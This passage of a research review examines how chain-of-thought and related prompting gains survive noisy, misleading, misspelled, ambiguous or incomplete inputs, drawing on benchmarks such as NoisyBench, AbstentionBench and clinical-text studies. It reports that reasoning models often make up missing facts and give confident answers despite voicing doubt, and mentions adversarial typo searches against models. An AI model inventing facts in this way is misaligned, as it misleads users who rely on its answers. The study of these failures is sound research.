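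| Extra steps per example | Score, irrelevant steps | Gain | Score, inaccurate steps | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.4 | +39.2 | 46.4 | +39.2 |
| 2 | 39.3 | +32.1 | 23.2 | +16.0 |
| 4 | 30.3 | +23.1 | 10.1 | +2.9 |
| 6 | 26.6 | +19.4 | 6.0 | −1.2 |

A prompt without examples contains none of this noise, so any accuracy lost here reduces the gain over that prompt by the same amount. Six irrelevant steps halved the gain, and six inaccurate steps eliminated it.

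This seems to contradict Schaeffer and colleagues, who found that examples with invalid reasoning helped Codex almost as much as valid ones. The difference may lie in how much the model had to learn from the examples. GPT-3.5 could hardly add in base 9 without them, so it depended on the procedure they demonstrated. Results on the other tasks only partly fit this explanation. On translating commands into sequences of actions, where GPT-3.5 was also poor without examples, the gain from examples fell from 23.9 points to 13.9 when the most inaccurate ones were used. Bad examples can evidently do harm even when the model has little need of good ones. On working out family relationships, clean examples added only 5.7 points to the score of 40.0 without examples, and the most inaccurate ones lowered it by 11.7.

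Self-consistency helped less than it had on GSM-IC. On base-9 addition, it added 15.1 points with clean examples, but only 1.5 when each example had six inaccurate steps. The 15.1-point gain was measured against single answers generated with a lot of randomness. When Zhou, Tao and colleagues turned the randomness off, a single answer scored 61.0% with clean examples, against 61.5% for the vote. With the worst examples, neither approach scored above 7.5%. If the examples in the prompt show the wrong procedure, most chains will follow it and the majority answer will be wrong.

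A single clean example was much more effective. The researchers showed the model that example next to each noisy one and asked it to rewrite the noisy explanation. They kept the rewrites that still reached the known answer, built several prompts from them and took a vote. With six inaccurate steps per example, this raised the score from 6.0% to 48.4%. The repaired examples helped, since the clean example alone would have given about 25%. When all the examples were clean, the same method added 14.3 points, compared with 42.4 under noise.

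Newer models may be better at ignoring irrelevant steps. *Fragile Thoughts* added such steps to a model's own partly written chain of thought, rather than to worked examples, and found a negligible effect on average accuracy. Only the small Ministral 3B had a clear drop, of 6%.

### Distractors in the surrounding context

In real use, an AI assistant often receives a question along with search results, attached files or a long earlier conversation. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) imitates this with NoisyBench, which covers 11 existing datasets, including questions about retrieved documents, reasoning problems, tests of social bias and customer-service tasks that require tools.

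Each question appears in four settings: alone, with random documents, with unrelated chat histories, and with what the researchers call hard negatives, texts that look relevant but don't help. Most of the added material is long, at over 12,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Seven reasoning models took the tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best clean average, and these are some of its scores:

| Test | Clean | Random documents | Unrelated chats | Misleading text |
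|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBEH-Mini, a short version of BIG-Bench Extra Hard | 70.2 | 66.3 | 58.5 | 35.2 |
| AIME 2025, competition math | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| MuSiQue, questions that combine several documents | 87.3 | 85.0 | 84.9 | 37.4 |
| Customer service for a shop | 74.8 | 70.4 | 40.0 | 25.2 |

Misleading text halved the score on BBEH-Mini but hardly affected competition math. A math problem states everything needed to solve it, so perhaps a model can more easily tell that the added text is irrelevant. Length alone doesn't explain the drops in score, because random documents were also long and lowered scores much less.

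The fall on BBEH-Mini is more serious than it looks because of how Lee and colleagues scored answers. On most tests they gave credit if any of several tries was right, and they used eight tries where the original benchmark didn't set a number. With eight tries, a model with a 30% chance of answering each question correctly on a single try would pass 94% of them. A score of 35.2 therefore suggests that misleading text made the model fail the same questions repeatedly. If so, self-consistency would be of little use, because it picks the most common answer from several tries and the right answer would often not be among them. On GSM-IC, by contrast, a right answer was almost always among the 20 sampled.

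The way the misleading text was written and checked calls for caution. The document questions use distractors already in those datasets, but Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the ones for the reasoning tests, with instructions to make each problem harder without changing its answer. A model also did the checking, which removed 2.7% of the questions. The instructions for the checks seem to describe a different kind of distractor, because they call it an "incorrect option" and require it to be a date if the right answer is a date. That makes sense for a multiple-choice test but not for a long document. Some distractors may therefore have altered a problem unnoticed. Gemini 2.5 Pro also had the largest fall of the seven models on BBEH-Mini, which could mean that text it wrote is especially confusing to it.

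Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox*, used distractors chosen by people. Doctoral students wrote questions based on recent theoretical papers in their own fields, then collected documents needed to answer them and others on the same topic that don't help. Fourteen models averaged 62.9% with only the relevant documents and 51.2% with both kinds. So distractors can do harm even when they aren't generated text, but the effect varies by model. GPT-5.2 scored 71.4% without distractors and 71.1% with them, while Gemini 3 Pro dropped from 68.3% to 53.7%. Truncation may explain part of the average drop, because the researchers cut the middle out of any input longer than 30,000 characters, so adding distractors could remove a document that the model needed. The experiment measured accuracy but did not compare prompts.

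The second feature of NoisyBench to be careful with is its average. Lee and colleagues combine the 11 scores *s* with a harmonic mean,

average = 11 / Σ(1/*s*)

which one very low score can drag down. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small open-weight model, provides the headline fall of about 80%, from 32.4 to 6.3 with misleading text. But its score on the shop's customer-service tasks went from 10.2 to 0.8, and that one score accounts for over 70% of the sum in the formula. By the ordinary average, the model fell from 48.5 to 26.8, or 45%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro the fall is 38% by the harmonic mean and 29% by the ordinary one. These are still large losses.

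#### What prompting added

Lee and colleagues also tried a prompt designed to help models find the relevant parts of a long input. They ran it on three models under each kind of noise and concluded that prompting rarely helps and often hurts. The harmonic mean makes its effects look erratic, ranging from −27% to +128%. Ordinary averages of the same scores give these gains in points:

| Model | Random documents | Unrelated chats | Misleading text |
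|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0 | −0.2 | +1.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | +0.3 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | +3.5 | −3.2 | +6.4 |

The prompt made almost no difference for the Qwen models. The 6.4-point gain comes entirely from two sets of multiple-choice questions about a model's self-awareness and wish to survive, and the other nine scores fell slightly on average. The two Qwen models' baselines are also puzzling. Qwen3-4B scores 18.7 on AIME with random documents here but 60.0 in the main results, so the settings may have differed.

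This part of NoisyBench measures a prompt's gain only on noisy input. Without scores for the same prompt on clean questions, we can't tell whether noise removed the prompt's benefit or whether it never had one. It also isn't a chain-of-thought prompt. All the models already reason at length without being asked, so the experiment can't show what asking them to reason would add.

In the comparison closest to a full test, Lee and colleagues let the models plan in several steps and use tools such as a document search and a calculator, then compared the results with those of the same models working alone. This workflow improved performance on clean questions but worsened it under all three kinds of noise, a reversal that a test on clean questions alone would not have shown. The workflow is more than a prompting method, however, because it also gives the models new tools.

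Lee and colleagues suggest three reasons for the reversal. The workflow makes a model more likely to rely on whatever is in its context, a wrong idea from one step becomes input to the next, and distractors lead to needless searches that bring in more irrelevant text. These explanations are plausible, and the second resembles what happened to Maria's soap, but the experiment didn't test them separately.

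#### Longer reasoning

If noise spreads from step to step, more reasoning might reduce accuracy. To check, Lee and colleagues generated five answers to each question and ranked them by length. On clean input, longer answers were more accurate on some tests and less accurate on others. With misleading text, longer answers were less accurate on every test they examined.

Ranking answers to the same question removes a common objection that hard questions lead to both long answers and wrong ones. It doesn't show that longer reasoning causes errors, because a model that has already made a mistake may write more when it has trouble reconciling the distractor with the question. An experiment would have to set the length of the reasoning in advance to test whether shortening it helps.

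A theoretical result suggests, by contrast, that longer chains of thought tolerate larger disturbances to the input. In *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived a limit on how much the input can change before the output changes by more than an acceptable amount. The limit rises with the number of steps, although even an infinitely long chain can't eliminate the effect of a disturbance. Both findings can be true, because a bound on disturbances to the input doesn't cover cases where a model treats a plausible but useless document as evidence and reasons from it.

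### Typing and transcription errors

Typing errors are a milder form of noise, since they add no false information. Their effect depends on whether they are accidental. In *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*, Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) wrote a program that searches for the most harmful errors. It finds the words that most influence the model, tries errors such as hitting a neighboring key or adding an extra space, and keeps the version most likely to make the model reply that it can't answer.

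The researchers tested questions from GSM8K, BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) and MMLU. Three open-weight models lost between 0.3 and 2.6 points on average with four random errors per question, and between 6.3 and 11.9 with four errors chosen by the program. GPT-4 fell only from 89% to 85% on BBH with eight such errors. An office worker's typos are more like the random errors, so the larger losses are better evidence about deliberate attacks than about hasty typing. Every prompt asked for CoT, so the experiment measured accuracy with CoT but not the gain from it.

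Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, come closer to measuring a prompting gain. They simulated typing errors in 12 languages, using each language's keyboard layout and making errors more likely in long words. People judged two-thirds of the English sentences natural, compared with about a third of those whose errors ignored the keyboard layout. The realistic errors also lowered the models' scores less. With errors in 40% of the words, Gemma 3 4B scored 42.7 on math problems in four languages, compared with 26.0 when the errors ignored the layout.

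Zhao and colleagues then varied the number of worked examples in the prompt from none to five. For the Gemma and Qwen models, accuracy on clean text rose with up to three examples, while the drop from clean to misspelled text stayed nearly the same. The examples therefore helped about as much with misspelled questions as with clean ones, so the gains carried over. Zhao and colleagues present the result as disappointing because the examples didn't make the models more robust. Examples did not help the OLMo models even on clean text, so those models had no gain to carry over.

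The result is an average over several tasks and languages, so a loss on one could cancel an improvement on another. The program also left numbers, number words and the instructions in the prompt unchanged. A real typist might enter 51 for 15, which changes the problem, and no prompting method can recover the intended figure from the text.

Tests that compare CoT with direct answers on altered text are rarer. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) reports one on commonsense and general-knowledge questions. It measures the flip rate, the share of questions on which the answer changes when the input does, and found similar rates with both kinds of prompt. This is consistent with a gain that carries over but doesn't establish one. A flip can turn a wrong answer into a right one as well as the reverse, so two prompts with equal flip rates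 can lose different amounts of accuracy. CoT also tends to add little on such questions even when the text is clean.

Speech transcripts contain other kinds of errors, such as misheard names and missing punctuation, and comparable tests on them are hard to find. *Can Speech LLMs Think while Listening?* (2025) reports that a speech model's accuracy on a spoken version of GSM8K rose from 8.7% to 17.5% after the researchers trained it to write out its reasoning as text. This suggests that written reasoning can help with spoken questions. Because the gain came from training rather than a changed prompt, it doesn't show how much a CoT prompt would help with a transcript full of recognition errors.

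## Ambiguous requests and missing information

An unclear request, unlike a noisy one, can leave the right answer in doubt because the text may not reveal what the person wanted. A prompting method can help a model infer the most likely meaning or make it more willing to ask, but the largest gains in these experiments came when the model received information missing from the original request. Few experiments directly test chain-of-thought (CoT) or rephrasing prompts on ambiguous requests. The evidence is better for training models to reason, which improved their answers to clear questions but made them less likely to abstain when a question had no definite answer.

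### Ambiguity, underspecification and disagreement

Suppose that on Wednesday the 10th, a manager tells an AI assistant, "Move my meeting with Dana to next Friday." The request is ambiguous because some people would mean the 12th and others the 19th. If the manager says only "Move my meeting with Dana", the meaning is clear, but the request is underspecified because it leaves out the new date.

The manager might instead ask whether companies should ban meetings on Fridays. The question is clear, but informed people disagree about the answer, so neither a missing fact nor more detail from the manager would settle it. A good reply explains the disagreement or gives an opinion and labels it as one.

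*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a problem as underspecified if the known facts leave more than one possible answer. In a guessing game, for example, knowing that an animal can swim leaves both penguins and dolphins. The degree of underspecification, *k*, is the smallest number of further facts that would always leave exactly one answer. A request to move a meeting has a *k* of 2 if the assistant needs both a day and a time.

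For ambiguity, Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, write the probability that a model gives answer *a* to question *q* as a sum over the possible meanings *d*:

P(*a* | *q*) = Σ P(*a* | *d*) · P(*d* | *q*)

P(*d* | *q*) represents uncertainty about what a question *q* means, and P(*a* | *d*) represents uncertainty about the answer *a* once the meaning *d* is settled. Gains on curated benchmarks are mostly improvements in P(*a* | *d*), because benchmark makers try to remove ambiguous questions, as WinoGrande's did.

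Researchers often use "ambiguous" and "missing information" loosely. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, class "Who was the president?" as ambiguous, although the question is missing a year. Their questions come from AmbigQA, a dataset of real search queries. Its annotators found multiple plausible answers for more than half of the queries.

### A ceiling on what reasoning can do

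Suppose that 70% of people who say "next Friday" on a Wednesday mean the later date, 30% mean the earlier one, and the message gives no further clue. An assistant that picks the later date with probability *r* is right with probability

0.7*r* + 0.3(1 − *r*)

This is highest when *r* = 1, which gives 70%. More reasoning can't raise it, because people who meant different dates sent the same message. Asking "Do you mean the 12th or the 19th?" could bring it close to 100%.

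Prompting can still raise accuracy when a model is below the ceiling. A model that chose each of the two dates as often as people mean it would be right 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), and taking a majority vote over many of its answers would raise that to about 70%.

The ceiling also reduces gains unrelated to interpreting the request. Suppose that CoT raises accuracy on a clear calculation from 60% to 80%. If the request has two readings and the model always takes the likelier one, which is wrong 30% of the time, the gain falls from 20 points to 14, even though CoT improves the calculation as much as before.

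The argument assumes that no other information settles the meaning, but such information often exists. If Dana's calendar shows a holiday on the 12th, the manager almost certainly means the 19th, and a model that checks the calendar can do much better than 70%.

An image can supply details that a question leaves out. For *What Users Leave Unsaid*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) collected 653 questions with images from Korean online communities, including one that asks how to remove "this" from a ceiling. A model rewrote each question to state what was missing, using the image and web searches but nothing further from the person who had asked, and three annotators checked the rewrites. On the rewritten questions, GPT-5's score rose from 48.0% to 57.6%, and the much smaller GPT-5 Nano's rose from 21.2% to 43.0%.

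However, some of that gain came from rewrites that helped the model answer the question, not just understand it. One rewritten question, for example, names the video game in the picture, which the model would otherwise have had to recognize. The rewrites also relied on a newer model and human corrections, so the experiment doesn't show that GPT-5 Nano could gain 22 points by rephrasing the questions itself.

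Built-in reasoning has a mixed effect on how well models use indirect clues. *PerSo* (2026) tested Qwen 3.5 models on conversations in which one person tries to persuade another. Turning on reasoning raised the largest model's accuracy at identifying emotions from 41.0% to 48.75%, but lowered a smaller model's accuracy at identifying intentions from 73.75% to 66.5%. An assistant needs to judge intentions when a request is ambiguous.

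An assistant can also avoid the ceiling by covering both readings. If the manager only wants to know whether Dana is free "next Friday", the assistant can report on both dates. That works less well when the assistant has to act, since it can't move one meeting to two days. Covering every reading also becomes unwieldy when there are many, and the ambiguous questions in Su and Cardie's sample had about 4.3 each.

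Finally, answering questions takes the user time. If a wrong date takes 20 minutes to fix, guessing loses the user an average of 0.3 × 20 = 6 minutes, so a question that takes one minute is worthwhile. If the mistake takes only two minutes to fix, the average loss is 0.6 minutes and the assistant should guess. This calculation holds only if the user knows the answer, which is less certain when the question is technical.

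### Rephrasing, reasoning and voting without the user

*The Prompt Report* describes only "a few prompting techniques" for ambiguity, several of which involve asking the user questions. *Rephrase and Respond* (2023) presents a method that needs no reply from the user, in which a single prompt tells the model to restate the question more fully and then answer it. The paper argues that common benchmarks contain ambiguities that people don't notice but that confuse models.

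Restating a question can plausibly fix that kind of ambiguity, because people agree on what the question means and the model only has to find the same reading. "Next Friday" is harder, because a model that rewrites it as "Friday the 19th" is guessing, and the ceiling still applies. If the model shows its restatement to the manager before acting, the manager can correct it, but the manager is then supplying the missing information.

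Cole and colleagues come closest to testing chain-of-thought prompting directly. They gave PaLM ambiguous questions from AmbigQA, with examples in the prompt that stated one reading of the question before answering it. They also tried other prompts, but the choice of prompt made little difference. Longer answers and explanations did not seem to improve calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Letting the model answer "unknown" was not an effective way to decide when it should decline to answer.

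Sampling several answers to each question worked better. Cole and colleagues sampled ten and measured how many matched the model's default answer. They used this agreement to decide whether the model should answer at all, whereas self-consistency uses similar agreement to choose the answer. The table gives the percentage of questions each model could answer while remaining 80% accurate. Flan-PaLM is a version of PaLM trained to follow instructions.

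| Model and questions | Confidence from the model's own probability | Confidence from agreement | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, clear | 44.2 | 45.4 | +1.2 |
| PaLM, ambiguous | 17.4 | 26.2 | +8.8 |
| Flan-PaLM, clear | 70.7 | 71.2 | +0.5 |
| Flan-PaLM, ambiguous | 27.3 | 52.9 | +25.6 |

Unusually, this gain is much larger on ambiguous questions than on clear ones, so a test with only clear questions would have missed most of its value. The method improves the choice of when to withhold an answer, while the answers themselves stay the same. It doesn't identify why the model is uncertain. None of the measures Cole and colleagues tried identified ambiguous questions well. The best was right 58% of the time on a set where 53% of the questions were ambiguous.

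The scoring was also generous, because an answer counted as correct if it fit any reading annotators had listed. A model could therefore score well without guessing what the person meant, and the 70% ceiling does not apply to a test scored this way.

*Clarifying Ambiguities* (Tang, Soulier and Guigue, 2025) cites earlier findings that CoT also helps models write better clarifying questions than a prompt without reasoning does. It proposes a more restricted version of CoT, in which the model first decides whether a search query has several meanings, is too broad or is too narrow. For "mirror effect in small room", the model might ask about the science of mirrors or offer tips on interior design. Tang and colleagues compare the model's questions with human-written ones and test them in simulated searches, where any improvement depends partly on the simulated user's replies.

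None of these experiments both compares CoT with direct answers on ambiguous requests and scores the answers against what the person meant. There is therefore little direct evidence on whether CoT's benchmark gains carry over to such requests.

### Reasoning and the willingness to abstain

Abstention means declining to give a definite answer because the question doesn't support one. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much of a drug to give a dog that needs 5 mg per kilogram of body weight, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. A model can abstain by asking for the weight, pointing out that it is missing or saying that it doesn't know the answer.

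AbstentionBench combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. It separates missing context, unclear intent and subjective questions, and also covers false premises, outdated facts and questions with no known answer. The main measure is recall:

recall = correct abstentions ÷ questions that call for abstention

To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the non-reasoning models they were built from. One pair was based on Llama 3.3 70B and the other on Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning models were more accurate on answerable questions, but their abstention was 24% worse on average, and it was worse even in math and science, where reasoning models usually excel.

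The researchers deleted everything before the final sentence of some math questions, including the numbers needed for the calculation. The reasoning models often made up the missing facts and solved the resulting problem. They often expressed doubt while reasoning but still gave a definite answer. A benchmark with only answerable questions would have shown the improvement in accuracy but not this behavior.

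A second experiment changed only how much the same model could reason, which is closer to the effect of a prompt. As one reasoning model's reasoning limit rose from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy improved, but its abstention stayed flat on one dataset and got worse on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

Kirichenko and colleagues also wrote a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, describing when the model should not give a definite answer. It improved abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models without making them abstain much more often when they shouldn't. This gain comes from the prompt alone, because the model needs no further facts to recognize that the dog's weight is missing. However, it still can't work out the dose until the owner supplies the weight. Kirichenko and colleagues consider the prompt useful in practice but doubt that it fixes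 the underlying weakness.

These models date from 2025 or earlier. A smaller model judged whether each response was an abstention, with 88% accuracy on a human-labeled sample. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in newer open-weight models. The models were told in the prompt that information might be missing and that, if it was, they should abstain and stop reasoning as soon as possible. Reasoning models from six families still did worse at abstaining than at answering, and the gap was larger than for their non-reasoning counterparts.

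Tsvilodub and colleagues also compared the models with 83 people. The people spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. The models wrote at least as much on unanswerable questions, although a quarter of that reasoning or less was enough to identify what was missing. The models often kept reasoning past that point, and the researchers suspected that repeated attempts at a solution led the models to answer anyway.

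One study retrained three models with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, rewarding correct results and penalizing any reasoning that continued after the model had worked out whether it had enough information. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average and reasoning became 44% shorter, while the models remained good at answerable questions.

The result suggests that the problem is less the model's reasoning than its failure to stop once it has identified what information is missing. It is unclear how widely the improvement applies, because the training and test questions came from the same two benchmarks. The improvement also came from retraining, since the prompt already included an instruction to stop early and that was not enough.

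### Getting a model to ask

Models often recognize ambiguity but don't act on it. Su and Cardie tested ten models, the newest from the GPT-4.1 series, on 1,000 AmbigQA questions. When prompted to say whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly identified roughly 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones, though they also flagged many clear ones. When prompted to answer, they nearly always did. Even the models that asked for clarification most often did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made the models' answers more accurate, but they asked for clarification even less often.

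A prompt can close some of this gap by having the model check for ambiguity as a separate step. *CLAM* (2022) uses examples to have a model judge whether a question is ambiguous, then has it write a clarifying question if so. Without such a prompt, the model almost never asked for clarification. The researchers checked 100 clarifying questions from each of three datasets and judged 84%, 99% and 95% to be the right thing to ask.

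Asking is only useful if the reply helps. The gain can be written as

gain from asking = share of tasks on which the model asks × (success with the missing information − success without it, on those tasks)

A prompt can change how often a model generates clarifying questions and what they cover, but the difference in success comes from information that only the user can supply.

#### Agents with incomplete instructions

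*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. It takes 48 computer tasks with complete instructions and makes the goal, context or constraints either ambiguous or missing. In one task, the complete instruction is to report a file's line count. The ambiguous instruction is to provide a suitable summary, and the instruction with a missing goal names the file but not what to do with it.

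Five models, including two GPT-5.6 models, attempted the tasks in four harnesses, which are programs that manage a model's tools and the information it receives. With complete instructions, they succeeded 76.5% of the time. Success required finishing the task without breaking any of its rules. This is how they did with incomplete instructions:

| What is unclear | Success if ambiguous | Estimated gain from asking | Success if missing | Estimated gain from asking |
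|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 25.0 | +6.6 | 12.5 | +24.1 |
| Context | 27.8 | +6.6 | 19.4 | +9.6 |
| Constraints | 33.7 | +3.1 | 0.0 | +3.2 |

For unclear goals, the two estimates average 15.3 points. However, nobody answered the agents' questions. Whenever an agent asked for information, Huang and colleagues replaced its result with the average result for the same task, model and harness when the instructions were complete. This assumes the agent gets a complete answer and uses it perfectly, so the gain might be smaller with a real user.

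Even by this optimistic estimate, the agents recovered only about a quarter of the loss from unclear goals, because they seldom asked questions. They asked in about 10% of runs in three of the harnesses and 26.6% in the fourth. The rate varied more between harnesses than between models, so the software around a model may strongly influence whether it asks.

The score of zero on tasks with missing constraints shows why asking matters. Agents finished 77.5% of those tasks, but in each case they broke a rule that the instructions had left out. An agent can't reliably deduce an unstated rule about which files it may open, but these agents could have asked for permission.

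#### Questions about software problems

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) measured what happens when an agent does get replies. They removed information from reports of real software faults, then had a model write questions before a coding agent started work. GPT-5 played the user and answered from the full report. The coding agent was the same each time, so the replies explain most of the improvement in the 250 tasks:

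| Who wrote the questions | Questions per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Full report, no questions needed | 0 | 41.6% |

CLARITI is an 8-billion-parameter model trained to ask relevant questions that users can answer. It succeeded on only three more tasks than GPT-5, a difference that could easily be chance, but it asked 41% fewer questions. The replies recovered 75% of the success lost to missing information.

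GPT-5 and GPT-5 Nano asked about as many questions, but GPT-5's questions led to a success rate six points higher, so what a model asks matters as well as how often it asks. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained a version of CLARITI without the reward for answerable questions, it solved only 24.4% of the tasks, barely more than were solved with no questions. Even with that reward, only about 37% of CLARITI's questions were about information that the full report contained and the shortened one lacked.

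#### Database requests

In *Beyond Correctness*, Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that turns ordinary requests into SQL, a language for retrieving information from databases. A request such as "rank the products" leaves out which measure to use and which order to put them in. The agent and the simulated user both ran on Claude Opus 4.8.

On 171 requests, accuracy was 22.8% when the agent had to write the SQL in one step and 74.3% when it could explore the database and question the user. The 51.5-point gain combines what the agent learned from the database with what it learned from the user. Prompting the agent to list and rank its questions before asking them raised accuracy to 79.5%. Its access to the database and the user did not change, so the extra 5.2 points can be credited to the prompt, though they amount to only nine requests. On two other sets of requests, the same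 prompt added 2.7 and 2.0 points.

The researchers also told the agent how many questions to ask. Accuracy rose from 64.9% with two questions to 88.9% with ten. This instruction also changes the prompt, but it works mainly by getting more information from the user. A growing share of the extra questions was wasted. With a target of ten, the agent asked an average of 4.8 questions about real ambiguities, 2.9 about unimportant details and 1.8 that the user couldn't answer.

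An agent free to choose how many questions to ask averaged 2.3 and scored 74.3%, well above its result when told to ask two. Some requests need more questions than others, so a fixed number does not suit them all. The agent also tended to stop asking too soon. With the planning prompt, it listed 4.1 questions on average but asked only 3.3.

Accuracy can hide this problem. When the agent chose freely, 40.4% of all requests ended with a correct result even though the agent never asked about at least one of the ambiguities. It guessed correctly, but the same guess could fail for a user who wanted something less common.

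The replies may also be more useful in this experiment than in practice. Li, Gong and colleagues kept only requests that the agent could solve once it had all the clarifications, and a simulated user doesn't get tired of questions.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues found the same tendency to stop too soon in problems from logic, medicine and other fields. In the logic problems, models reasoned well enough to reach the right answer when given every missing fact, but they struggled to find out what they needed. Telling a model how many facts were missing only slightly improved its choice of which ones to request.

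#### Research reports

A wrong guess is harder to notice in a long report than in a failed computer task. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied agents that search for sources and write reports with citations. They first looked at how three junior researchers revised their questions after seeing an agent's answer. The original questions most often lacked limits on scope, such as a period or place. Many also lacked precise technical terms or any stated preferences about the answer.

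Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from existing test questions, for example by replacing the name of a class of drugs with "pain relievers". Reports from three agents covered less of what the full question asked for, especially when the scope or the technical terms were missing. The citations supported the reports' claims about as well as before, so checking only the citations might not reveal that a report had answered a different question.

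The agents usually showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. When they did notice, they mostly stated an assumption and carried on. In three of four comparisons, reports with stated assumptions lost more quality than reports that showed no awareness of the gap. This may be because agents state assumptions mainly when a question is especially vague, not because stating them makes a report worse. A stated assumption also lets the reader spot a misunderstanding and ask again, a benefit that scores for a single report don't measure.

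## Clinical notes and other working documents

Working documents often combine difficulties that other tests treat separately. A hospital note may contain irrelevant history, abbreviations and gaps, and the person asking about it may not say what form the answer should take. The largest comparison of models with and without a prompting method on such documents uses clinical text. Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting lowered the average score of most models, while five worked examples raised the scores of nearly all of them on the same tasks. Built-in reasoning also helped in models where it could be switched on and off, so the CoT result doesn't mean that reasoning is useless for clinical text.

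### An early step from puzzles to applied tasks

WinoGrande tests common sense by itself, but people at work need it while doing something else, such as translating a message. *CRoW* (Ismayilzada, Paul and colleagues, 2023) tests it within six applied tasks, using pairs modeled on Winograd's twin sentences. Three of the tasks are translating, replying in a conversation and summarizing a dialogue. The others are closer to text annotation: identifying a news writer's intent, deciding whether an argument supports a belief, and deciding whether an action is safe.

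For most tasks, workers wrote down a piece of common knowledge that links a text to a correct answer, then changed at most five words of the answer to contradict it. One headline warns that melting glaciers in China could lead to water shortages, and the writer's intent is to convey that climate change is showing its effects. Changing "effects" to "causes" makes the stated intent wrong, but checkers would reject a change to "results" because the intent would still be correct.

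Models then judged whether each answer was acceptable. Of 13 systems, including GPT-4, the best scored about 18% lower than people on individual answers and about 37% lower when it had to judge every answer to a text correctly. These are gaps in accuracy and don't show how much a prompting method helps. The models are also now old.

The questions in CRoW are still curated. Ismayilzada and colleagues left out fact-checking, for instance, because suitable wrong answers were hard to write. And a model that can judge a finished translation may not be able to produce a good one.

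### Chain-of-thought prompting on clinical text

*Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie et al., 2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks in nine languages. The tasks come from *BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu et al., 2025), a benchmark assembled from hospital records, case reports and online consultations between patients and doctors. They include predicting whether a patient will die in hospital, diagnosing a disease, listing the drugs in a note, assigning billing codes and answering a patient's question.

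Each model saw the same texts under two prompts. One demanded the answer in a fixed format, with the instruction "DO NOT GIVE ANY EXPLANATION". The other asked the model to work step by step and provide a detailed analysis before the result. Wu, Xie and colleagues report that 82 of the 95 models scored lower with CoT. Of the 13 that improved, ten gained less than a point. These are some of the results, with gains calculated from unrounded scores:

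| Model | Direct answer | CoT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.8 | 43.3 | −1.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.2 | 42.1 | −2.1 |
| GPT-4o | 44.2 | 40.7 | −3.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.9 | 36.8 | −3.0 |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct (July 2025) | 34.1 | 36.2 | +2.2 |

The last row shows the largest gain of any model. GPT-4o's two scores each have a margin of error of about 0.8 points, so its loss is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of texts.

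The wording of the prompts doesn't explain the losses either. Wu, Xie and colleagues wrote four more pairs of prompts and tried all five pairs on four models. CoT lowered the score in all 20 comparisons, by 1.2 to 3.4 points, even though two of the CoT prompts told the model to reason as a clinician would.

GPT-4o was also one of the 14 models for which Sprague and colleagues found an average CoT gain of about 15 points on BIG-Bench Hard. That gain did not carry over to these clinical tasks. It is harder to say why, because the tasks differ from the benchmark in both the kind of reasoning they need and how messy the text is. Testing a cleaned-up version of the same notes would help separate the two, but the clinical study didn't include one.

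### Stronger and weaker models

Wu, Xie and colleagues conclude that stronger models withstand CoT better. They sorted the models into fifths by their direct-answer scores and averaged each model's loss as a percentage of that score. Weaker models start from lower scores, however, so the same loss in points is a larger percentage for them. Averaging the losses in points from the results for individual models gives a different picture:

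| Models, by direct-answer score | Average loss, as a percentage | Average loss, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Top fifth | 5.8% | 2.4 |
| Second fifth | 6.7% | 2.6 |
| Middle fifth | 7.2% | 2.4 |
| Fourth fifth | 8.6% | 2.4 |
| Bottom fifth | 9.9% | 1.9 |

CoT lowered scores by almost the same number of points in the top four groups of models, and by fewer in the bottom group. The weakest models may have lost less because their scores were already low. A hospital that chose a model from the top group instead of the fourth would get better answers, but CoT would still lower the model's score by about as many points.

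One model, BioMistral 7B, also greatly raises the bottom group's average loss. It was trained on medical text and lost 47% of its score. Without it, the group's average loss would be 7.8%, lower than in the group above.

### Long reasoning and reasoning that strays from the note

To see whether longer reasoning did more harm, Wu, Xie and colleagues took four models and sorted each model's CoT responses to each task into ten groups by length. For each group they calculated

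relative change = (CoT score − direct score) / direct score

on the same texts. GPT-4o's loss grew from roughly 5% to 15% as its reasoning got longer. For Me-LLaMA 70B, a medical model, it grew from about 5% to 22%.

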